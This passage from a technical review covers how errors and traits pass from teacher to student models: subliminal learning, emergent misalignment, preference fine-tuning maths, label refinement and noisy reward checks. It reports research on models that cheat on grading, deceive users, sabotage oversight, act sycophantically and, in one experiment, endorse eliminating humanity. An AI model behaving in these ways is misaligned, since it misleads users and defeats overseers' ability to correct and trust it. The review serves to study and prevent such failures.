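The errors in all of these datasets were requested. The teacher model that generates an assistant's training data is usually meant to give correct answers, and there are several reasons to expect its mistakes to generalize less than requested ones.

Every answer in the basic bad-advice datasets is wrong, and when wrong answers were mixed with correct ones, misalignment appeared only once 25% were wrong. Human audits of instruction data mostly found a smaller share of serious errors than that. Self-Instruct's data had more, but many of its faulty answers were partly correct, and few would look like an attempt to do harm.

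A teacher model's accidental errors also have less in common than six thousand pieces of bad advice, which all fit one character who gives bad advice. The accidental errors are scattered among good answers that such a character would not give, so adopting the character would raise the loss on most of the data.

A student model can infer bad faith from a wrong answer only if it can detect that the answer is wrong. If it would make the same mistake as its teacher, it can't tell the wrong answer from a correct one. Strong models often make the same mistakes, so this probably applies to many accidental errors. By the same reasoning, the riskier case would be a weak teacher and a strong student that can detect the teacher's errors. None of these experiments tests this directly, since GPT-4o wrote the bad advice on purpose and could presumably have given correct advice.

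Deliberately wrong answers might also carry traces of the instruction to be wrong, which unintended mistakes would lack. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments suggest that these traces are not the whole explanation. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher when they were inaccurate, yet it still became misaligned. A reward model that consistently scores plausible mistakes above correct answers gives a similar signal, even if nobody intended it.

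Two of the team's other experiments more closely resemble training on accidental flaws. In one, models learned to cheat on real programming problems by exploiting how their solutions were graded. They did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived users more often and sabotaged oversight more readily. In the other, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on data written by people. After five to ten steps, it became mildly misaligned but also slightly incoherent, so its odd answers may reflect general damage more than a new character.

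The bad-advice datasets show what consistent errors can do, but not how often ordinary errors have the same effect. Testing this would be fairly simple, but no one has done it with a current model. Researchers would take an ordinary teacher model's answers, correct the mistakes in one copy, train a large student model on each copy, and test both students on questions far from the subject of the mistakes. The closest attempt, Weber-Genzel and colleagues' preliminary test, used a small, old model and measured only word overlap.

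### Subliminal learning

The effects so far all begin with a bad answer. Subliminal learning needs none: a teacher's trait passes to a student through data with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described it in July 2025, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The basic experiment has five steps:

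1. Give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every conversation) that makes it love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
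5. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

Training GPT-4.1 nano on numbers from a teacher with the system prompt raised the share of answers naming the owl from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the prompt had no such effect.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used as the teacher a GPT-4.1 model that had become emergently misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output and trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions. In the experiment closest to real practice, the misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned,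 including some that endorsed the elimination of humanity, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

Developers often have a model attempt a problem many times and then train on the successful attempts. In that procedure, the teacher and student share a base model and every answer is correct, as in the mathematics experiment.

### Why a shared base model matters

Numbers generated by one model generally did not affect a student model built on another. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly started from the same initial weights.

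A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and suppose the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step $\Delta_T$ that lowers some loss $\mathcal L_T$. The argument is shortest if the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. On any input, the step changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. The student's first step toward those outputs is then

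$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student's weights never move against the teacher's change, and they move partly along it unless that change has no effect at all on the outputs being imitated. Because $\Delta_T$ is the direction that lowers $\mathcal L_T$, the student also gets better at whatever the teacher learned, even if the inputs have nothing to do with it.

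The argument requires both models to have the same $J$. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so a step toward the teacher's outputs can move its weights in any direction. The theorem covers only a single small step, so it does not predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps on sampled text. In experiments, preferences for some animals transferred and preferences for others did not, for no obvious reason.

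### Why filtering by content fails

A content filter checks examples one at a time, but the signal consists of slight shifts in how often the teacher picks one acceptable answer over another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a preference for owls makes a teacher write a certain number 1.2% of the time instead of 1%. No single sequence reveals the shift. In 10,000 sequences of ten numbers, however, that number will appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, a difference more than six times the usual random variation. Training can pick up the shift because it combines evidence from the whole dataset.

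Cloud and colleagues found that even a model of the same kind could not detect the signal in the training examples. When they put the examples into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, its preferences did not change. Stricter filtering doesn't help either if no single example contains anything objectionable.

The trait can still be recoverable from the data as a whole. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, turn the problem around and search for the system prompt that makes the dataset most probable. For a prompt $s$, the expected loss is

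$$\mathcal L(s) = H(p_{s^*}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_s),$$

where $s^*$ is the prompt the teacher actually had and $H$ is the entropy of its answers, which does not depend on $s$. The second term is zero when $s = s^*$, so no other prompt fits better. In practice the search is only approximate, but in 18 of 20 attempts it produced a prompt naming the right animal, such as one describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method needs access to the teacher's base model, and its main tests used number sequences and simple preferences.

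### The dispute over the cause

In 2026, several teams offered explanations that lead to different views of how much subliminal learning matters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a single steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. They compute the teacher's vector as

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big],$$

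where $h$ is the activity inside the model on input $x$. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait almost stopped transferring. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference.

This account explains some of the unevenness. Of 16 animals, the ones students picked up were generally those whose vector could change the model's stated favorite when added directly. For four animals the vector had no effect, and none of those transferred. The account may also explain why different base models do not affect each other, since they represent the same concept by different directions.

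Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, put more weight on the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their width, called the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training at rank 8 involves 0.4% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and vanished when they trained all the weights.

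The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student model that had acquired a preference for wolves under Qwen's default system prompt named them in 50% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three open models, and a low-rank correction is a natural way to add one fixed direction. The accounts differ mainly on whether the effect is a general hazard or specific to certain settings. The strongest results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so neither team could check whether it uses LoRA. Hu and colleagues trained only the student's word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and produced the effect in models that had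 seemed immune. This suggests that the effect doesn't strictly require LoRA's added matrices, and the theorem doesn't assume LoRA either.

The steering-vector account also seems incomplete. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary Alpaca instructions. They removed everything related to letters or spelling, then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on 11,000 of the answers. The table compares the student with the best steering vector they could find.

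| | Accuracy at counting letters |
|---|---|
| Original model | 27.3% |
| Original model with the best steering vector | 48.8% |
| Student of the letter-counting teacher | 59.8% |
| Teacher | 95.2% |

On texts with more occurrences of the letter than the teacher's training covered, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model was never right. So the student had learned something that a single vector at one layer does not capture. However, all of the students in this work used LoRA. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, also transferred only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled text.

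*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider effect, in which a teacher's fondness for a subject passed from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, an unrelated model, through Alpaca-style answers that did not mention the subject. The mechanism may well differ from the one in the number experiments. Blank and colleagues note that some effects of a steering vector are specific to one model and others are not. Numbers carry mostly the model-specific effects, while answers to open-ended instructions can carry shades of tone and emphasis that any model could learn from. If the mechanisms do differ, "subliminal" covers both signals that are meaningless to other models and signals that are too faint for a reader to notice.

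The narrow effect should not reach Olmo 3, because the teachers behind most of its reasoning data come from other model families. It is more relevant to developers who train on their own models' output, as OpenAI did in the loop that spread references to goblins. The wider effect could reach any model trained on another model's open-ended answers.

A student can also pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. In Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that favored emerald raised the student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. In 75% of their 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. Both groups of students named a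 cat as an animal they loved in about 40% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had picked up the subject without the teacher's attitude toward it, although the attitude did make a difference for owls and the color crimson. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss a real effect.

### Telling the three routes apart

A student can copy an error, generalize from it, or pick up a trait from data that contains no errors. These cases need different remedies. To help tell them apart, one could correct every wrong answer and retrain the student, and also train a student with a different base model on the original data. The table gives the results to expect, based on the experiments so far.

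| Route | After correcting the wrong answers | In a student with another base model | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error copied | Disappears, unless the student already made it | Usually still appears | Inputs like the flawed ones |
| Error generalized | Disappears | Depends on the model's size and the kind of error | Questions on unrelated subjects |
| Trait carried without error | Remains | Disappears with number sequences, but may remain with open-ended answers | Questions about the trait and its neighbors |

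These routes can also occur in sequence. In the mathematics experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher became misaligned by generalizing from insecure code, and the student then became misaligned by training on the teacher's correct solutions. Checking the student's data against an answer key would have found no errors, because the only flawed examples were in the teacher's training data.

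## What preference fine-tuning can correct, and when repairing the data works better

Most assistants go through preference fine-tuning after SFT, so a judge may catch an error the student copied from its teacher. How much the judge's preferences change the model depends on β, which keeps it close to the SFT model, and on how often the training pairs include a correct answer. A developer can also use the same judgments to replace bad training answers and then repeat SFT.

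### How far preferences can move an error

The objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback has an exact solution. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $y$ runs over all possible answers. Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

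$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big].$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

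Suppose that every right answer to a question has a reward higher by Δ than every wrong one. The odds of a wrong answer then become

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{wrong})}{\pi^*(\text{right})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{wrong})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{right})}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

Reward models and DPO both assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers the right answer with probability $a = \sigma(\Delta)$. Then $e^{-\Delta} = (1-a)/a$, so the result depends only on the inherited error rate, the raters' agreement and β.

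Suppose a student model has inherited an error and makes it 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If raters prefer the right answer 80% of the time, $e^{-\Delta}$ is 1/4. At β = 1, preference fine-tuning divides the odds by 4, to 2.25 to 1, which is an error rate of 69%. At β = 0.1, it divides them by $4^{10}$, or about a million, and the error practically disappears.

| Raters who prefer the right answer | Error rate at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
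|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 36% | under 0.001% |
| 60% | 86% | 80% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

When raters are evenly split between the right and wrong answers, preference training doesn't change how often the model makes the error, whatever the value of β. When most raters prefer the wrong answer, training makes the error more common, and much more common if β is low.

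A low β is also risky for questions that the SFT model mostly gets right. Suppose the model makes some other error only 10% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer that error to the correct answer, perhaps because it sounds more confident. The error rate rises to 14% at β = 1 and to 87% at β = 0.1. A β low enough to almost remove one error can therefore make another common, and a developer usually has to choose a single β without knowing where the raters are wrong.

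### Where training falls short of the formula

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived the same formula and compared it with real models. They measured how often a model gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the other. Perfect training would have brought Zephyr 7B, an open model trained with DPO, to between 86% and 100%, depending on β. The actual figure, adjusted for answer length, was 54%. DPO rarely corrected a pair that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

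The DPO loss helps explain this, because it rewards change relative to the reference model, not the final ranking. Whole answers can differ enormously in probability. Suppose the SFT model makes a particular wrong answer 500 million times as likely as the right one. At β = 0.1, raising $\sigma$ to 0.8 on this pair multiplies the odds in favor of the right answer by about a million. This removes most of the initial loss on the pair, but the wrong answer is still about 500 times as likely as the right one.

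This result doesn't translate directly into error rates, because the test compares two particular texts and a model can phrase a right answer in many ways. Chen and colleagues don't recommend the test as a measure of quality. The models are also old, though *Rethinking DPO* (2025) still lists difficulty correcting wrong rankings among DPO's known limits.

Two assumptions behind the formula often fail. The first is that the raters' true rate of agreement is known, but most datasets have only one verdict per pair. If no similar pair has the opposite verdict, the loss keeps falling as the odds grow, and the length of training limits the change more than β does. The second is that the model can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when a model can't represent the true reward, DPO can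 reverse the order of preferences or lower the average reward.

### When right answers are rare

A judge can correct an error only by comparing it with something better. In the usual procedure, both answers in a pair come from the SFT model. If a share $e$ of its answers contain the error, the share of pairs that contrast a wrong answer with a right one is

$$2e(1-e).$$

The share of pairs in which only one answer contains the error is 50% at an error rate of 50%, 18% at 90%, and about 2% at 99%. At 99%, 10,000 pairs contain about 200 useful comparisons, and a judge who is right 80% of the time gets about 40 of them wrong. In 98% of the pairs, both answers contain the error, so the judge can choose between them only on other things, such as length or tone. Rare choices also change slowly under training that samples from the student, as the experiments with planted errors showed.

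Adding answers from another model avoids this shortage. Even a poor answer can help if the other answer in the pair is worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) demonstrates this by counting the sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 of these sections on average. SFT on answers with fewer sections lowered that average, while DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had more sections than the rejected one raised it, even when both answers had fewer than 5.9. Preference training can therefore make a model better than the best example it trains on, which SFT on the same example can't do. Olmo 3's preference pairs, built from the answers of a large and a small Qwen3 model, rely on the same idea.

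A preference pair can correct an error only if its two answers differ on that error. If both answers call 1900 a leap year, preferring one over the other can't teach the model that it wasn't.

### Wrong preference labels

Random mistakes by the judge weaken the correction but don't reverse it. If each verdict flips with probability $\epsilon$, a preference of $a$ becomes $a(1-\epsilon) + (1-a)\epsilon$. For example, if a fifth of the verdicts flip, an 80% preference becomes 68%. At β = 1, the inherited error then falls from 90% to 81%, compared with 69% without the flips. At β = 0.1, it still falls to about 0.5%.

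Several methods are designed to correct for flipped comparisons. rDPO adjusts the loss for an assumed overall flip rate, much as Natarajan and colleagues did for ordinary labels. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead give each comparison its own noise term, with a penalty that keeps most of these terms at zero. *Reliability-Weighted DPO: Penalized Weights* (2026) compares a new weighting method with these approaches in simulations where the flipped comparisons are known. The new method estimated the true preferences most accurately, but the differences were small.

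These methods identify comparisons that conflict with the rest, so they are poorly suited to a judge with a consistent bias. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested such a bias by training Llama 2 7B on preferences in which 5% to 15% of the verdicts favored the more harmful answer. They then scored the harmfulness of the model's replies, where lower is better.

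| Method | 5% biased | 10% biased | 15% biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.51 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| rDPO | 3.38 | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| Afzali and colleagues' method | 2.54 | 2.72 | 2.94 |

rDPO, which corrects for random flips, barely helped at the lower rates and did harm at the highest. The better method first teaches the model to show the bias whenever a special marker appears in the prompt. It then trains the model on the main data while pushing its ordinary answers away from those it gives when the marker is present. Each bias needs its own set of examples, so the developer has to know what the bias is. In a test with a bias toward long answers, rDPO had the highest win rate and also wrote the longest answers, which suggests that the GPT-4 judge may have shared the bias.

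### DPO with an unreliable judge

The experiments so far vary only the preferences. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used SFT answers that contained errors and a judge of later answers that also made mistakes. They tested three tasks with known or reference answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), writing SQL database queries (BIRD), and a mixture of Alpaca instructions and unsafe requests (SaferPaca).

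The researchers used a small model as a stand-in for an unreliable teacher. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to half of the training questions and had it answer the other half. They trained the judge from the same small base model to pick the correct answer over poor answers from partly trained versions of the teacher. The teacher and judge may well share errors because they share a base model. The researchers then trained a larger student with SFT on the teacher's answers and several rounds of DPO on the judge's choices. The teacher-student pairs were Gemma 2B with Mistral 7B, Mistral 7B with Llama 3 70B, and Gemma 2B with Llama 3 70B.

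After SFT, the students were more accurate than their teachers in every setting but clearly less accurate than copies trained on the correct answers. DPO should have closed some of this gap, but with the unreliable judge it improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Old data can't explain this, since the student wrote new answers for each round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that sampling new answers each round normally works better than DPO on a fixed dataset.

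To find the cause, Ye and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a perfect judge that compared answers with the answer key. DPO then improved the student, so the faulty SFT data hadn't made correction impossible. But DPO was more effective when the student had first learned only from the teacher's correct answers.

They also varied β from 0.01 to 10. With the perfect judge, lower values gave larger gains because the student could move further from its SFT starting point. With the unreliable judge, low values reduced accuracy, and only a narrow range of high values improved it. A mixture of the two judges gave results in between.

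The formula predicts this conflict. A student with many inherited errors needs a low β to get rid of them, but a high β is needed to keep it from learning the judge's errors. Ye and colleagues describe the failure as overoptimization, in which the model keeps improving by the judge's standards while its real accuracy falls. They had already limited the damage by using only the 15% of verdicts in which the judge was most confident. When they used all the verdicts, accuracy after one round was 32% instead of 36%.

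### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues' alternative uses the judge to repair the training answers. Each round of iterative label refinement has six steps:

1. Split the training questions, with their current answers, into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the student's base model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on. On its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.
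4. Where the new answer differs enough from the current one, for example in its final number, ask the judge which is better.
5. Replace the current answer where the judge prefers the new one, starting with the most confident verdicts and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the whole revised dataset.

A student retrained from the base model doesn't carry over errors from the previous round, except those still in the data. It also isn't penalized for differing from the earlier SFT model, and after a single round it differed from that model far more than a DPO-trained student did.

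Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and models. The table shows the mathematics accuracy, in percent, of a Mistral 7B student with a Gemma 2B teacher.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| cDPO (another loss for noisy labels) | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| DPO comparing new answers with training answers | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
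| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The fourth method, the most informative comparison, collects much the same kind of verdicts as label refinement but uses them for DPO, and its accuracy still fell after the second round. How the developer uses the verdicts therefore seems to matter more than which answers the judge compares. Refinement gained only about two points over the rounds shown, though. With a perfect judge, the training answers eventually became about as accurate as those of a model trained on the answer key, or slightly more accurate.

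An idealized calculation shows why repairing the data can go further than a preference penalty allows. Suppose 90% of the training answers on some topic contain an error, the student reproduces that rate in its new answers, and the judge picks the right answer from a mixed pair 80% of the time. A wrong training answer meets a right new one in 9% of cases, and the reverse also happens in 9%. The judge makes the correct replacement in 7.2% and the harmful one in 1.8%, so the error rate in the data falls to 84.6%. In general, each round changes it by

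$$-e(1-e)(2j-1),$$

where $j$ is the judge's accuracy on mixed pairs. If the judge's mistakes are independent from round to round and there is no cap on replacements, the rate after six rounds is about 24%. Preference training with the same 80% agreement and β = 1 stops at 69% however long it runs.

The formula also shows that refinement shares the main weaknesses of preference training. Refinement makes the error more common if the judge is right less than half the time. At an error rate of 99%, one round removes only 0.6 percentage points. If every training answer about 1900 calls it a leap year, both half-trained copies will probably give the same answer, leaving the judge no alternative to select. Refinement works on the same errors as pseudolabel correction, which are those the student can already avoid on unfamiliar questions.

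### Replacing answers without a judge

The judge helped even though the student was more accurate than its training answers. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of training answers in each round with the student's own, without any comparison, the resulting models got worse in all four settings.

This is surprising, because swapping in answers from a more accurate source should make the data more accurate. Ye and colleagues suggest the cause is model collapse, the gradual loss of quality when models train on unselected model output. A change in the kind of error may also contribute, because the errors that survive SFT are mostly consistent ones, which a new model copies more readily. Selecting answers with even a poor judge removes some of these errors.

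Data can also be repaired without a judge by inserting artificial mistakes into correct solutions, each followed by a correction, in the hope that the model learns to correct itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with three small models on multiplication and Sudoku. On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model recognized 94% of artificial errors but only 8% of errors like those it would make itself. On multiplication, the same model corrected 99% of artificial errors but only 40% of natural ones. The artificial multiplication errors included over 95% of the models' own, so poor imitation of real errors doesn't explain that gap. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to practice on its own mistakes in the context where it makes them, as it does in reinforcement learning.

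### Label refinement with people

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with human supervisors. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 Alpaca instructions, with one to two minutes for each. For each round of DPO and of label refinement, workers compared 1,000 pairs of answers, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each. The student was Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4o judged the results.

After two rounds, label refinement had improved the student more than DPO. With a low β, DPO improved the student quickly and then stopped helping, while with a high β it improved the student slowly. In one case, a worker had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature. The student proposed an answer that described the method correctly, and another worker chose it to replace the first worker's explanation.

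Workers were at least moderately confident in preferring the student's answer for more than 20% of the questions, but they accepted fewer replacements in the second round. The student may have run out of clear improvements, or its answers may have become harder to assess in the time allowed. The results most resembled the simulation with faulty answers and a reliable judge, so a minute was probably enough to compare most pairs. Workers could also catch mistakes they made in a hurry by looking again, but a teacher with a misconception would repeat the error however often they looked.

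The comparison covers only DPO, not reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and the base models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers suggest that the two approaches could be combined by running preference training after several rounds of refinement. Preference training that starts from a better SFT model needs to change the model less, so it could also work with a higher β.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

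In mathematics and coding, a program can often replace the judge by checking the final answer or running tests. Developers commonly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train on the resulting scores. The model writes several answers to each question, the program scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question wrong. Leaving out any penalty for moving away from the reference model, they find that it changes at the rate

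$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(p)$ is the standard deviation of the scores. $J$ is the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If tests pass 90% of correct programs and 40% of faulty ones, $J$ is 0.5.

In this theory, any checker with a positive $J$ eventually drives the error to zero, though a less accurate one takes longer. When $J$ is zero, the error stays the same on average, and when $J$ is negative, the error grows until it dominates. In experiments with Qwen2.5 3B on Python problems, accuracy also rose during training when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

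Without a penalty, training has no stopping point like the 69% at which preference training stopped. But the student must still produce some right answers. Even with a perfect checker, an error rate of 99% initially falls about 127 times more slowly than one of 50%, and a rate of 100% never changes.

The theory assumes that, given whether an answer is right, the checker's mistakes are random. This assumption fails when a teacher model writes the answer key. On a question where the teacher's answer is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and always accepts the teacher's wrong one, so $J$ is negative on that question even if the key is correct on most others.

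### Wrong answer keys

Earlier work had reported that models trained with entirely wrong answer keys did nearly as well as models trained with correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked that data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original check had missed alternative solutions and different ways of writing the same answer.

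They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all of which had wrong answer keys written by the same model. Accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than with correct keys, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for formatting its answer correctly. During training, the average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because the model could easily reproduce its own mistakes. With several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than before training.

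Accuracy fell at every level of contamination, including by 1.5% when a tenth of the answer keys were wrong. When half were wrong, five modified algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, did about as well as plain GRPO, and none came close to the accuracy achieved by training on correct keys.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, the database task that Ye and colleagues also used, and found errors in 372 (62%). Correcting these errors raised accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1% across five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, while switching to a training algorithm designed for noisy rewards brought no consistent gain. Ye and colleagues' SQL results are also less certain, because the reference answers used for their teacher, judge and test scores probably contained many errors.

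Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, explain that a wrong label in the answer key does the most harm when the model sometimes produces the same wrong answer, because training then rewards it. They call such labels active. If the model never produces that answer, the label is inactive: all the model's attempts get the same failing score, and it learns nothing from the question. A label that repeats an error the student inherited through SFT is active almost by definition, so a developer who uses the same teacher's answers for SFT and as the answer key would first teach the student the teacher's mistakes and then reward it for them.

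Online label refinement corrects wrong reference answers during training. For each question, it tracks the model's most common answer. That answer replaces the reference answer if it has become more frequent over time and has also been the most common overall. When half of the reference answers were replaced with strings the model was unlikely to write (inactive labels), the method raised Qwen3 4B's average score on six mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. Across all levels of contamination, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones, which are wrong answers the model was likely to write.

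The method works because correct keys on some questions improve the student's reasoning on others. But the supporting theorem assumes that the student initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one in the key. This assumption fails if the student has inherited an error and makes it 90% of the time, so the method then has no basis for changing the key.

A few verified answers could break this circle. *TraPO*, one of the methods described in *DE-Venus* (2026), tracks how the student's answers develop on unlabeled questions and keeps the questions where this development resembles that on a small verified set. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025), 50 verified examples were enough to improve model-written labels on simple classification tasks. To correct inherited errors, the verified sample would need to include the topics on which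 the teacher is consistently wrong.

### When self-agreement entrenches an error

Online label refinement relies on answers that the student gives repeatedly. Consistency training applies the same idea more generally, training a model to give consistent answers across different samples, wordings or answer formats, usually without any correct labels. One version samples three answers and trains on the one with the highest average probability under the model. Another has the model revise its draft and trains on the revision.

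If a model has a systematic error, repeating an answer isn't evidence that the answer is correct. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested how consistency training affects existing misbehavior. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs.

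| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading cues in the training data | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | 25% |

The sycophantic models were trained on examples in which users proposed correct solutions to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The models then confirmed wrong solutions too. Training answers that were all correct had similarly taught Tülu 3 to reject true premises. One method makes a model's internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue match its activity on a clean prompt. It reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19 points on average.

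Africa and Mani's explanation is that sycophancy is a stable habit, while reward hacking takes many different forms. The answers of a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much on the reward hacking task as on the sycophancy task. Training for agreement keeps what is stable, so it would probably also keep a teacher's consistent misconception, though the experiments didn't test this.

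Training on one unselected answer per question had almost no effect on sycophancy, which suggests that selecting or revising answers caused the increase. Selecting answers with a separate reward model also made sycophancy worse. Training on unselected answers reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, whereas Ye and colleagues found that replacing answers without judging them lowered accuracy. Self-training can therefore reduce an unstable behavior without making a model more accurate.

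The effects varied widely between runs, and the faults were artificial. In a few exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself, increased reward hacking instead of reducing it. Among Llama models, it raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base versions but hardly at all in versions that had already had instruction and preference training. Africa and Mani therefore recommend dealing with stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing the model again afterwards.

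## Whether inherited behavior is removed or only hidden

If a student model stops making its teacher's error after preference fine-tuning, the training may have removed the error or only masked it. A masked error is absent in ordinary tests but returns under other prompts or after slight retraining, whereas a removed error doesn't readily come back. To tell which has happened, researchers sample many answers, write prompts that resemble the flawed training data, retrain the model briefly, or examine its internal activity.

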